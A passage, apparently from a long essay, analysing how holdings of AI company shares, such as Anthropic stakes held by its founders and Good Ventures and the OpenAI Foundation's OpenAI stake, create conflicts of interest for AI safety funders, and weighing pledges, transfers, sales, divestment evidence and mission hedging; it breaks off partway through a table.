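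A pledge to unnamed recipients can also influence charities before they receive any money. Once the invented couple announce that they will give $1.6bn to good causes, the policy institute knows it could receive some of it. It might soften its draft law to keep its chance of a donation, and if the couple then broke their promise, they would have influenced the institute without giving it any money. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on Anthropic's latest safety policy, has written that the company's employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofits that might review it. The policy requires reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic, and a reviewer hoping for a large donation comes close to having one. Some groups, such as the model evaluator METR, refuse such gifts.

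Even a gift unrelated to AI may buy goodwill. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on CNBC that at least one Anthropic co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. The donation may help the children a lot, but it could also please an administration that has power over Anthropic's business.

The defence is that the donor gives up most of the gain. A founder with $20bn who keeps the pledge ends up with $4bn, and someone who only wanted to be rich would have no reason to give away the other $16bn. This is a good answer to the charge of greed, but it is less reassuring about bias. Few people could spend $20bn on themselves, so they would otherwise have used the last $16bn to gain influence, and a donor who chooses the recipients can still do that. The founders can already enjoy the goodwill from their pledges, but the defence will be much stronger once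 they have handed over the shares.

### Making a pledge binding

The founders' promise would be hard to enforce even if they dropped the word "revocable", because no particular charity could show that the money was meant for it. A binding version would need to name a recipient, a number of shares and a deadline. American courts sometimes enforce pledges to a named charity, especially when the charity has already spent money because it was counting on the gift, but the law varies by state.

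A founder could, for example, sign an agreement with the sponsor of a donor-advised fund to deliver 190 million shares within a year of the end of the lock-up. The sponsor could sue if he didn't deliver them, and he could choose the final recipients later. He would have to deliver the shares himself, because if his private foundation paid his personal debt, US tax law would treat the payment as self-dealing, meaning a use of the charity's money for its founder's benefit.

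Making the gift early avoids the need for enforcement. Longterm Wiki argues that the period before a listing is useful partly because donors can commit themselves before they have cash in hand. It estimates that giving shares directly also saves a Californian about 37% in capital gains tax compared with selling them first. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their shares into a nonprofit before the listing, but for most of the founders' stakes that period has passed.

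Donors have decent reasons to delay choosing recipients, since they may learn more about which charities work or find that a promising one has become wasteful. A donor-advised fund allows that delay, so these reasons don't justify leaving donors free to keep the money.

### Checking whether a donor has paid

The first step is to establish how many shares the donor owes. Daniela Amodei held about 241 million shares according to the S-1, so she would need to give away roughly 193 million if the pledge covers everything she held then. A dollar target would be misleading because, if the share price rose, a gift of relatively few shares could look like half of the promise.

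As directors of a listed company, she and her brother must normally report changes in their holdings on a public form, Form 4, within two business days. The same rule applies to the other founders if they count as executive officers. The form distinguishes gifts from sales, but a gift may go to a relative or a family trust, so a reader has to check the notes for a named charity. If a founder's total falls by 50 million shares and the forms show only sales, charity has received nothing yet.

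A gift to a private foundation will later appear on the foundation's Form 990-PF. A gift to a donor-advised fund formally satisfies the pledge, but these funds have no minimum payout, so the money could stay there for decades. Outsiders would have to ask the donor for a list of the grants the account has made.

The Public Benefit Fund needs different checks because Anthropic owns both the fund and the shares in it. Anthropic has promised that in the coming months it will publish details of how the fund will be governed. Readers can check whether those details give anyone outside the company the power to make the fund pay out, and whether later accounts show that shares or cash have reached a recipient.

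## Moving the shares into a charity

Anthropic's founders can still revoke their pledge, as Canelakes reported, but a donor who has transferred shares to a charity cannot take them back. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have transferred their Anthropic stake to a charity. If the share price rises, the charity gains instead of them, and it is probably the one that funds much of the world's AI safety work.

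### The Moskovitz and Tuna transfer

In the New York Times report excerpted by Jacobine, the couple's spokesman, Mike Levine, said they moved their shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling them on the stock market. He would not name the nonprofit.

Longterm Wiki appears to be wrong that Moskovitz moved only a $500m portion of his stake, and that he did so in November 2025. Forbes published its account of the transfer that month but dated the transfer itself to early 2025, as Wise (2026) noted in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025), published the same month, mentioned the transfer without a date, which may have added to the confusion. The spokesman's date matches Forbes's, so early 2025 is the one to use. Wise also quotes Moskovitz as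 writing that the couple's Anthropic shares are "entirely in our foundation", which leaves none in his own name.

That remark also strongly suggests that the recipient was Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. Moskovitz had made it by September 2026, so it is odd that his spokesman declined to identify the recipient in November. The explanation may be mundane, such as a holding company between the couple and the foundation. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, has written that the shares did not go there.

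The couple's tax deduction depends on what kind of charity received the shares. A donor who gives unlisted shares to a private foundation can generally deduct only their purchase price, while a donor who gives them to a public charity can deduct their full market value. Anthropic was unlisted in early 2025, so if Good Ventures received the shares, the couple gave away hundreds of millions of dollars in stock for a deduction based on a much lower purchase price. In that case, they probably didn't do it for the tax break.

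Tuna and Moskovitz kept control of the money, at least if it went to Good Ventures. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a summary of the foundation's tax returns, lists Tuna as president and Moskovitz as secretary and treasurer in the year to June 2024. They were two of its three directors. If that is still the board, the couple have a large say in how the foundation votes its shares, when it sells them and what it does with the proceeds.

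### Checking Bass's claims against the tax return

Bass, who posts on X as kevinnbass, claims that Good Ventures holds the shares, that they are worth more than $7.7bn, and that they make up most of its portfolio. The foundation's Form 990-PF is the obvious place to check.

Moskovitz's words are better evidence than the tax return for Bass's account of where the shares are. Wise reports that Good Ventures' latest return names hundreds of listed companies but not Anthropic, and groups private equity and venture capital under general headings. The return almost certainly covers the year to June 2025, because the next one was not due until mid-November 2026. It should therefore include a gift made in early 2025. Private foundations must also attach a schedule giving the description, value and date of each large non-cash gift. So either the couple gave Good Ventures a company or fund that owned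 the shares, or whoever prepared the schedule described the gift in general terms, or the shares went to a different nonprofit.

The foundation's total assets don't show whether it received a $500m gift. They rose from $7.94bn in June 2024, by ProPublica's figures, to $10.1bn in the latest return. That increase could easily include a $500m gift, but it could also reflect an ordinary year, since the foundation received $801m in contributions in the year to June 2024 and $1.9bn the year before.

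The $7.7bn is a maximum, although Bass presents it as a minimum. Forbes estimated that the donated stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, and 0.8% of the $965bn at which investors valued the company in May 2026 is $7.7bn. The true figure could be much lower. A $500m stake was about 0.8% of Anthropic in March 2025, when investors valued the company at $61.5bn, but 0.27% that September, when they valued it at $183bn. If Forbes based its $500m on the September valuation, the stake was worth about $2.6bn in May 2026. Later share issues would lower both the $7.7bn and the $2.6bn a little.

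Whether Anthropic makes up most of the portfolio depends on which figure is right, and on what has happened to everything else the foundation owns. Suppose that the $10.1bn included Anthropic at $500m and that the other $9.6bn has not changed in value since:

| Anthropic's valuation | Size of the stake | Value of the stake | Share of the foundation's assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $965bn (May 2026) | 0.27% | $2.6bn | 21% |
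| $965bn (May 2026) | 0.8% | $7.7bn | 45% |
| $1.5tn (listing price) | 0.8% | $12bn | 56% |

On these assumptions, Bass's claim was not quite true when he made it in September, even using his own figure for the stake, but it may have become true when the company listed. Dividing $7.7bn by the $10.1bn on the return gives 76%, but that compares a 2026 stake with a 2025 balance sheet. Even on the lowest estimate, about a fifth of the foundation's money is in one company, which is more than enough to create a conflict of interest.

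Bass's boldest claim is that METR, which tests Anthropic's models, is on Anthropic's payroll. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, although they give it a lot of free access to their models. When a foundation sells Anthropic shares, the buyer provides the cash, and Anthropic cannot stop the grants that cash funds. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, readers of Bass's post also objected that nobody had found a direct grant to METR from Coefficient or Good Ventures.

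A weaker version of his claim holds up. According to Kindora, a database of funders, Good Ventures' recently reported grants include $2.5m to the Centre for the Governance of AI and about $4.6m to MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. If the foundation owns the shares, both groups have a funder that would be poorer if Anthropic failed.

Outsiders may have to wait until 2028 for better evidence. Anthropic is now a listed company, so the foundation's future returns should name it, but the first balance sheet after the listing will be for June 2027, and the foundation could file it as late as May 2028. A Form 13F might show the shares sooner. Good Ventures could also settle the question at any time by publishing the number of shares.

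### The same shares under a different owner

The invented couple can follow Moskovitz and Tuna by giving their foundation all $2bn of their shares in X. On the same assumptions about the grant and the law as before, the transfer changes the sums as follows:

| | Before the transfer | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Couple's shares in X | $2bn | None |
| Foundation's shares in X | $6bn | $8bn |
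| Couple's expected loss from the grant | $4m | $0 |
| Foundation's expected loss from the grant | $12m | $16m |
| Total expected loss | $16m | $16m |
| Foundation's yearly payout at 5% | $500m | $600m |
| Cut in the payout if X falls by 20% | $60m | $80m |

The total stays at $16m because every share still has an owner. The $80m is the foundation's $1.6bn loss expressed as a yearly budget, not a further loss. It would pay for eight grants a year the size of the policy institute's.

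The transfer fully answers the charge that the couple fund AI safety to make themselves richer, because they have given up their personal interest and sceptics don't have to guess whether they will keep a promise. But the $10m project now in effect costs the foundation $26m, up from $22m, so the foundation has become more reluctant to pay for the law.

How much this changes their behaviour depends on what they had planned to do with the $2bn. If they would have spent it on themselves, they now have one less selfish reason to oppose the law. If they always meant to give it away, a fall in X's price would bother them about as much after the transfer as before, because they already thought of it as charity money.

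The transfer can also weaken recusal. While the couple owned $2bn of X, a conflict policy that covers only private interests would have kept them out of the decision. Once the foundation owns the shares, they have no private financial interest to declare and can vote on the policy institute's application, even though they still know the people at X and now have $8bn of the foundation's money to protect.

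### What Moskovitz's call to slow down can show

On the day Anthropic listed, the New York Times published a statement by Moskovitz saying that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing". He added that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." He had expressed similar worries in several social media posts.

On the first day of trading, he told a national newspaper that Anthropic was moving too fast. Someone who wanted above all to protect the value of its shares would not have said that, so the statement is evidence against the cruder accusations. But after the transfer, he would not personally lose money if the price fell. That may have made it easier for him to speak, and it means the statement can't show that he would put safety ahead of his own money.

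In the statement, Moskovitz also asks less of Anthropic than it may seem. He wants every leading company to slow down, which could leave Anthropic in front, and Anthropic's chief executive had already called for slower development. A demand that Anthropic stop while its rivals continued would have been much worse for the value of the shares.

Moskovitz could still be biased about particular companies. The New York Times reports that he fell out with OpenAI's leaders after donating to it, and he later sat in on Anthropic's board meetings as an observer. He could sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still judge Anthropic more kindly than OpenAI. His public views are also weak evidence about the grant investigators who decide which proposals reach him. His $480,000 for PauseAI Global is better evidence than the statement, though it is small compared with a stake worth billions.

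### What US law requires of the foundation

Federal law limits what a private foundation can own and do, and imposes special taxes on foundations and people who break these rules. The rules address some abuses of the transfer, but not the conflict in the policy institute's application.

The rule against self-dealing bans nearly all business between a foundation and its insiders, who include its large donors, its managers and their close families. The invented couple could not buy their shares back from the foundation, even at a generous price, or use them as security for a personal loan. But if they had kept their $2bn and persuaded the foundation to turn down the policy institute, they would have protected their own money without doing any business with the foundation, because rejecting a grant isn't a transaction.

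Under the rule on excess business holdings, a foundation and its insiders together can generally own no more than 20% of a company's voting shares. A foundation that exceeds the limit because of a gift normally has five years to sell the excess. Congress wanted to stop families from using charities to keep control of their businesses, so it limited how much of a company a foundation can own, regardless of how much of the foundation's wealth that stake represents. The $8bn of X would break the limit only if X were worth less than $40bn. With at most 0.8% of Anthropic, Good Ventures would be well within the limit even if those shares were its only asset.

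The rule on jeopardising investments is more relevant, because it bars managers from investing so carelessly that they put the charity's work at risk, but it does not apply to donated shares. If the invented foundation already had 60% of its assets in X and spent $2bn on more, the tax authorities might ask whether its managers had been reckless. The couple can give it $2bn of X shares without raising that question. State law partly fills this gap. Most states require a charity to diversify its investments unless it has a special reason not to, and to decide within a reasonable time whether to keep the assets it receives.

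Finally, a private foundation must pay out roughly 5% of the value of its investments each year, mostly in grants, so the amount rises with the share price. If Good Ventures has $7.7bn of Anthropic shares, it must pay out about $385m a year for those shares alone, slightly more than the $377m it paid out in total in the year to June 2024. The minimum may not matter much to Tuna and Moskovitz. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna said they were approaching "a spend-down rate", which means giving money away fast enough to use it up. A foundation that intends to spend everything will have to sell its shares at some point, but the payout rule doesn't require it to sell the AI shares first.

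### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation owns shares in OpenAI because the company grew out of it, not because anyone transferred them to deal with a conflict of interest. The foundation kept about 26% of the business when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI valued this stake at $130bn and that the agreement with regulators left the nonprofit's board in charge of the company. The foundation owns little else, so by any estimate it depends on one AI company far more than Good Ventures does.

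If a law cut OpenAI's value by 20%, the foundation would lose $26bn. If the policy institute's $10m project raised the chance of such a law by one percentage point, the foundation's expected loss would be $260m. The project would in effect cost the foundation $270m, so it would have to do 27 times as much good as an unrelated project of the same size, and few proposals would do that much.

Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, as Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) explains, so several rules for private foundations do not apply to it. It does not have to pay out at least 5% of its assets each year, which would be $6.5bn at the $130bn valuation. It planned to spend at least $1bn in 2026. A private foundation with 26% of a company's voting shares would also usually have to sell some of them.

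Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, defends the arrangement by pointing out that the nonprofit's stake grows as OpenAI succeeds, which gives it more money for charitable work. A better argument is that the OpenAI Foundation can tell the company what to do, whereas a funder that owns only cash can pay people to study or criticise an AI company but can't direct it. Under conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached to the restructuring, a safety committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the company from releasing a model. If the committee used that power well even once, it might do more for safety than many years of grants. Some defenders also point to the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, which controls the maker of Ozempic and spends its income from the business on science and health.

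Critics reply that the people who are supposed to control the company also run it. In January 2026, the nonprofit and the company shared all but one of their board members. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told the Chronicle that the two are tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles". She contrasts this with California's health insurers in the 1990s, whose charitable assets went to new foundations with separate boards when the insurers became for-profit. Critics also point out that the Novo Nordisk Foundation has an independent board and a long record of large, predictable grants.

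OpenAI's nonprofit has a much thinner record of grantmaking. Its expenses fell from $51m in 2018 to $3.3m in 2019, the year OpenAI set up its for-profit business, and it made only $7.5m of grants in 2024. It has since promised $25bn for health and for protection against AI's risks, but had published no timetable when the Chronicle asked. In late 2025 it gave $40.5m to more than 200 community groups. One of them, PICO California, which belongs to a coalition that campaigns for tighter oversight of OpenAI, received $450,000 with no special limits on its advocacy and planned to keep campaigning. That counts in the foundation's favour, but a grant to a community network puts much less of the $130bn at risk than a grant to support a law that would restrict OpenAI's models.

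Taylor's defence accurately describes an institutional financial interest. If the foundation can do more good whenever OpenAI is worth more, its directors have a charitable reason to oppose almost anything that would make OpenAI worth less, including some of the safety measures they are there to impose. The argument from control is stronger, but it doesn't justify keeping the whole stake. The foundation's right to appoint the company's directors is separate from its 26% share of the company's value, so it could probably sell some shares and stay in charge. The coalition is pressing it to diversify because a fall in AI shares could wipe out much of its money before any charity receives it.

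## Selling the shares or refusing to buy them

When donors give their AI shares to a charity, the charity takes over the financial interest. Selling the shares to outside investors removes that interest from grantmaking, because the buyers have no say over AI safety grants. A funder can also avoid the problem by never buying the shares, though it usually has to decide years before anybody knows what the shares will be worth.

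### Wei Dai's refusal

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had written about the dangers of AI for many years, declined Anthropic's invitation to invest in its first funding round, which valued the company at about $1bn. He later explained that he didn't want to signal that starting another AI laboratory was good for safety, or that he trusted Anthropic's leaders to be careful enough. He also wanted to avoid becoming biased in the company's favour in what he thought and said.

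Dai suspected that Anthropic had approached people in the AI safety community for their implicit endorsement. He also considered that it might have wanted safety-minded shareholders to hold it to account. But as he remembered the terms, a separate company would own the shares and its manager would cast the votes, so investors like him would have had a financial interest in Anthropic without any say in how it was run.

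At its listing, Anthropic was worth about 1,500 times as much as in that first round. An early investor's gain would be smaller, because the company has issued many new shares since, but Dai still gave up a great deal of money. One reader asked him to prove that he had refused because of safety and not because he expected a poor return. The earliest evidence he could offer was a comment from 2023. Public filings don't record declined investments, so a funder who wants outsiders to believe in a refusal should publish the reasons at the time.

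### Tallinn's policy and the replies

Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's Series A round, describes his policy roughly as "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He believes Dustin Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute have done much the same. Tallinn argues that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that he gives away more when he is richer. He adds that his giving is needed most if AI advances quickly, which is an argument for holding AI shares as a hedge.

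In most of the alternative histories Tallinn can imagine, venture capital firms would have funded Anthropic from the start, as they funded other companies founded by people who left OpenAI. One of his critics came to agree that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway. If so, the company would have gone ahead even if Tallinn had refused to invest, and his shares would have gone to investors with no plans to spend the gains on safety.

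An endorsement is harder to replace than cash. Another commenter argued that most of Anthropic's early staff joined because people in AI safety seemed to approve of it, and that this approval therefore accounted for a large part of the company's value. Tallinn found it plausible that pointing to investors like him had helped with recruiting, but wasn't sure. At the time, he had worried that investing would signal approval, and he discussed this with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent sceptics of AI companies. He still doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

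Tallinn is probably right that Anthropic could have raised the money elsewhere. But he also thinks its founders did not want venture capitalists' appetite for profit to shape their early strategy. If so, he and Moskovitz gave Anthropic something ordinary investors couldn't, which weakens the claim that others would have invested instead.

The critics also worried that investing would limit what people could say afterwards. One commenter thought Dai could have invested and said publicly that he wasn't endorsing anything. The reply was that companies shut critical investors out of later funding rounds and hint that they should keep quiet. An investor who lobbied for regulation would also be acting against his own financial interests, and his friends would want him to side with the company.

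Tallinn's and Moskovitz's behaviour fits this only partly. Tallinn has called for governments to cap the computing power used in training, and on the day Anthropic listed, Moskovitz told it to slow down. But both were rich enough not to need a place in the next funding round, and Moskovitz had already given his shares away, so a smaller investor might have said less.

One critic proposed that Tallinn publish his concerns about a company before investing in it, so that engineers thinking of working there could read them. Tallinn answered that, outside AI, he couldn't remember worrying that a startup would do more harm than good. That left open whether he would publish his concerns about AI companies, where doing so would be most useful.

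His policy also depends on being able to sell the shares, because until the sale an investor has the conflict of interest without the money that was supposed to justify it. He acknowledged that owning shares he couldn't easily sell greatly limited his giving, and that the policy works badly if very powerful AI arrives soon.

Refusing to buy shares in X would have been expensive for the invented foundation too. Without its $6bn stake, it would have $4bn of other assets, plus whatever the original purchase money had earned elsewhere. At a payout of 5%, it could give away about $200m a year instead of $500m. It would judge the policy institute's $10m application without worrying about X, but it would have $300m less to give each year, enough for 30 grants of that size.

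### How a shareholder sells

Before a company goes public, a shareholder may need its permission to sell. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Anthropic warned that any sale or transfer of its stock without its board's approval was void, and named eight trading platforms. Some large sales have gone through, such as the FTX bankruptcy estate's sale of its Anthropic shares for about $1.3bn in 2024. But a funder that needs permission has to ask the company its grantees may be criticising, which gives it one more reason to stay on good terms with that company.

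After a listing, shareholders no longer need permission to sell, though the lock-up still delays most sales. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that each founder may sell 29% of their shares about 180 days after the debut. Finding buyers should then be easy. At the highest estimate, 0.8% of Anthropic, Good Ventures owns about 145 million shares. Investors traded 857 million on the first day, according to MarketWatch, although they will trade fewer on ordinary days.

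The tax depends heavily on who sells the shares. The US government takes up to 23.8% of a rich individual's long-term gains, and California can take another 13.3%. A private foundation pays 1.39%. If the invented couple paid almost nothing for their $2bn of X, selling it themselves would cost them up to $476m in federal tax. If they gave the shares to their foundation and it then sold them, the tax would be about $28m. Moskovitz and Tuna have already taken the first of those two steps.

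Selling everything in one day may push the price down and invites suspicion that the seller had private information. That suspicion is a particular problem for AI safety funders, because some of their grantees test the companies' models. US insider-trading rules partly address this with 10b5-1 plans, which fix the timing, amount and price of sales in advance. A shareholder sets up the plan while holding no important private information. Anthropic has considered making all its employees use such plans, according to The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO The Information reports*.

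A schedule also lets a funder announce the sale beforehand, so nobody can connect a particular sale with a particular grant. But the conflict lasts as long as the schedule. If the invented foundation sold its $6bn of X in equal monthly amounts over two years, it would still own $3bn after 12 months. An application from the policy institute in that month would carry an expected loss of $6m. The foundation would need outsiders to decide such applications until the last sale.

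Even then, it might not get much credit. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, presented the founders' sales of about $280m each as bad optics, but admitted that nobody could determine their motives. Novaknown points out that the share price for those sales was set before public trading began, so the founders weren't reacting to the fall. They also sold very little, with Dario Amodei selling about 1.4% of his holding. People who worry about conflicts of interest want insiders to own less, but many others will read any sale as greed or a loss of faith.

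### Where the proceeds go

Suppose that the invented couple and their foundation sell all $8bn of X. They could keep the money in cash, or put it into a broad investment fund that has 2% of its assets in X. Ignoring tax, the fund would leave them with $160m of X between them:

| | Before the sale | Proceeds in cash | Proceeds in the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in X, direct or through the fund | $8bn | None | $160m |
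| Couple's expected loss from the grant | $4m | $0 | $0.08m |
| Foundation's expected loss from the grant | $12m | $0 | $0.24m |
| What the $10m grant in effect costs the foundation | $22m | $10m | $10.24m |

Either way, the foundation can now judge the policy institute's proposal almost entirely on its merits. It can also compare laws fairly. While it owned shares in X, it stood to gain $3m from the project on safety reports and lose $12m from the project on capping training. After selling the shares for cash, it no longer stands to gain or lose money from either project.

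A broad fund may be more exposed to AI than its stake in X suggests. According to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Amazon and Google own Anthropic shares worth about $316bn combined, so a fund that owns both also indirectly owns a little of Anthropic. A law that hurt X might also hurt chipmakers and data-centre owners. If a quarter of the couple's and foundation's $8bn were in companies whose shares would fall by 5%, the expected loss from the grant would be another $1m, three times the loss from the fund's stake in X. That is still small next to the original $16m, and a fund that excludes AI companies and their main suppliers would avoid most of it.

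An outsider can check the foundation's next Form 990-PF to see whether it still holds shares in X, and can look up the holdings of any fund it bought instead. The couple's own sale is much harder to confirm unless they have a role at X that requires them to report it.

### Karnofsky's reasons for not selling in full

The forum reader who objected to Holden Karnofsky's move to the Carnegie Endowment also asked whether he would do anything about his financial interest in AI companies, such as selling the shares. The reader guessed that few people stood to lose more than Karnofsky from a pause in AI development. Karnofsky replied that his wife, Daniela Amodei, wasn't planning to sell all her equity, though she might sell or donate all of it later.

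Karnofsky began by pointing out that selling the shares was his wife's decision. He was right, and nobody should expect a husband to sell his wife's property, but who can sell the shares doesn't determine how much the conflict matters. A federal official in his position would normally have to step aside from matters that affect her shares. Karnofsky's reason works best as an argument for recusal, and he had given up his authority over grants.

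He also wrote that the shares carried important votes, so selling or donating all of them could affect how Anthropic was run. That was a serious reason in 2024 but is a weak one now, because a founder who keeps 2% of his or her ordinary voting shares also keeps a say over the special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes. For Amodei, 2% is about 4.8 million shares, worth about $400m at the listing price. She could sell the rest once the lock-up allowed it, and her expected loss from a grant like the policy institute's, aimed at Anthropic, would fall from $40m to $0.8m.

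She would give up some ordinary votes. MarketWatch counts 7.73 billion voting shares of the kind sold to the public, which together carry 49.9% of the votes, so her roughly 238 million give her about 1.5%. These votes could matter if the founders disagreed. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders can't agree, the special share follows the split among ordinary voting shares. The special share disappears once the group that controls it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. A founder might reasonably keep some extra shares in case either happens, but that doesn't explain keeping $20bn worth.

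Karnofsky's other reason was that selling would do little to reduce his real or perceived conflict, because he couldn't claim to be impartial while married to Anthropic's president. He has a good point about what he could do after selling. If the marriage alone disqualifies him as an independent judge of Anthropic, a sale would cost the family a lot without changing that.

But selling the shares can make the conflict much smaller even if it doesn't remove it. A law that cut Anthropic's share price by 20% would cost Amodei about $4bn, so her husband has more to worry about than he would if she only worked there. The argument also goes too far, because it implies that her pledge to give away 80% of the shares does nothing to address the conflict. The $280m sale in November barely reduced the conflict, lowering her expected loss from the example grant by about $0.6m.

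### Trustees who may not own shares

Anthropic already separates voting power from financial interest for the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds a single share that lets the trustees choose a majority of the company's directors but pays them nothing. When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, became a trustee in June 2026, Anthropic said that the trustees own no equity, don't share in the profits and are paid only for their time and service. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 announcement of the arrangement, called the members "financially disinterested".

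Karnofsky's point about votes doesn't apply to this rule, because a trustee can have a lot of influence over Anthropic without gaining when its shares rise. The rule is also easier to follow than a demand to sell, because trustees accept it before they join, when most of them have nothing to give up. They are in much the same position as the advisers in the experiments who could turn down a conflicted payment.

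Trustees can still have other ties. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust, used to be a managing director of GiveWell, which Daniela Amodei's husband co-founded. According to Anthropic (2026), Zachary Robinson was a trustee until January 2026 while running the Centre for Effective Altruism. That charity has relied heavily on money from Moskovitz and Tuna. The published rule covers the trustees' own equity, profits and pay, but doesn't mention donations to the charities they run. Those donations could become large if the founders keep their pledges. Existing trustees also choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic.

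A foundation could apply the same rule to everyone who approves its AI grants, and check compliance once a year against their tax records or brokerage statements. That would deal with personal holdings at little cost. But the hypothetical foundation's trustees would still be responsible for $6bn of X, so the foundation would have to sell its shares too.

### What a sale does to the company

Some people want funders to sell because they hope it will hurt AI companies. When a foundation sells Anthropic shares on the Nasdaq, the buyer pays the foundation, and Anthropic neither gains nor loses cash. But these people hope that many sales will push down the share price. Anthropic would then have to give up a larger stake for each dollar it raised, which would raise its cost of capital (the return that investors demand for funding it) and make some projects no longer worth starting.

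Research on earlier campaigns suggests that this effect is usually small. In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) studied how share prices responded to the boycott of apartheid South Africa, as American lawmakers imposed sanctions, pension funds sold their holdings and companies left the country. They found little discernible effect on the companies with South African operations or on South Africa's own financial markets. The boycott may still have worked politically by making apartheid harder to defend, which share prices wouldn't reflect.

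Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The impact of impact investing*, calculated how much investors who avoid a company's shares should affect its cost of capital. The effect depends on how much of the market's money those investors hold, how many companies they avoid, and how closely the avoided shares move with the rest of the market. If they move closely together, other investors need only a slightly lower price to buy more of the avoided shares.

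*The Impact of Impact Investing*, as summarised on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025), estimates that socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of American stock market wealth. This raises the cost of capital for the companies they avoid by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point. For a company raising $10bn to build a data centre, that is $440,000 a year. *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies* (Stanford Graduate School of Business) reports that the effect rises to 8 basis points under a trade group's much higher estimate of the money involved. The data centre would then cost an extra $8m a year, which is still unlikely to stop a company from building it.

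Some evidence suggests a larger number. Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) describes a 2019 study of companies' ratings for environmental, social and governance conduct. Companies rated one standard deviation lower had expected returns 13 basis points higher per month, or roughly 1.6 percentage points a year. That would be a real burden on a company. But investors may demand higher returns from badly rated companies because they expect lawsuits and new regulation, so this gap can't be attributed to people refusing to own the shares.

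AI safety funders are a small part of the market for Anthropic's stock, so a sale by all of them would probably have even less effect than the campaigns in these studies. The studies are much less relevant to Dai's refusal, because they cover large portfolios of listed companies with millions of possible buyers. A new private company has only a handful of investors, and who they are can affect who comes to work there. Someone who wants to slow an AI company down therefore has a better case for refusing to fund it early than for selling its shares after it lists.

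None of this matters much to a funder who sells to remove a conflict. The invented foundation's expected loss from the policy institute's grant falls from $12m to zero even if the sale doesn't move X's price. A small effect on the price actually helps the foundation, because it can then sell $6bn of shares without losing much of the money it plans to give away.

### The Rockefellers and oil

The Rockefeller Brothers Fund, a New York foundation whose money came from Standard Oil, spent years paying for work on climate change while owning shares in fossil fuel companies. In September 2014 it announced it would sell them. The fund had about $860m, of which roughly 7% was in fossil fuels. It started with coal and tar sands, and took several years to sell the rest because some of the holdings were inside private investment funds that it couldn't leave early.

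The sale didn't ruin the fund's finances. The fund later reported that its investments had beaten their benchmark over the five years after it announced the sale. But the timing was lucky, because oil prices roughly halved within a few months of the announcement. And 7% of a portfolio is much easier to replace than the 60% that the invented foundation has in X.

Selling also failed to protect the family's charities from accusations of bias. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund and the smaller Rockefeller Family Fund had supported journalists who investigated what ExxonMobil knew about climate change. When the Family Fund announced in 2016 that it would sell its own fossil fuel holdings, ExxonMobil said it was not surprised, because the charity was already funding a conspiracy against the company.

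If the invented foundation sold its shares and then paid for the safety law, X could make the same complaint. But the foundation could at least answer that it had no financial stake in the law, which it cannot do while it owns $6bn of X.

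## Keeping the shares as a hedge or for influence

A funder can admit that its AI shares create a conflict of interest and still defend keeping them, either as a hedge or for influence. If the invented foundation sells its $6bn of shares in X and AI then advances quickly, the foundation will be much poorer than if it had kept them, just when safety work may need money most. By selling, it also gives up any say in how X behaves.

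### Mission hedging

Roth Tran (2017) argues in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* that a foundation should sometimes own more of a company whose business it opposes than an ordinary investor would. She named this strategy mission hedging. For example, a foundation that fights lung cancer might own tobacco shares. If smoking increases, the shares should rise, so the foundation has more money when more people need its help. The foundation loses money if smoking declines, but it then has less to do.

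In Roth Tran's model, the foundation invests its endowment, and then a shock changes both the amount of harm and the value of the investments. The foundation spends what it has left to reduce the harm. Tobacco shares are a good hedge if they pay off when an extra dollar would do the most good. Roth Tran gives two reasons a dollar might do more good as a problem grows. The damage may accelerate, as when a species loses the last of its habitat. Or the remedy may work in proportion to the problem. For example, a campaign that persuades 1% of smokers to quit helps more people when more people smoke.

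Roth Tran told the American Economic Association that this was "a specific strategy for specific foundations" and not an argument against divestment in general. A university has no single cause to hedge. Good Ventures is somewhere between a university and a single-cause foundation, because it also gives a lot to global health. Roth Tran expects a smaller benefit for foundations with several missions.

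The condition is easy to write down. Let R be what a dollar invested today grows to, and v the good that a dollar of grants does when the foundation spends it. The expected good from each dollar invested is:

E[Rv] = E[R]E[v] + Cov(R, v)

E means the average over possible futures. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if R and v tend to be high at the same time. If two investments have the same average return, the one with the higher covariance does more good.

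Suppose that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that a granted dollar does three times as much good if progress is fast:

| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on AI shares | 3 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
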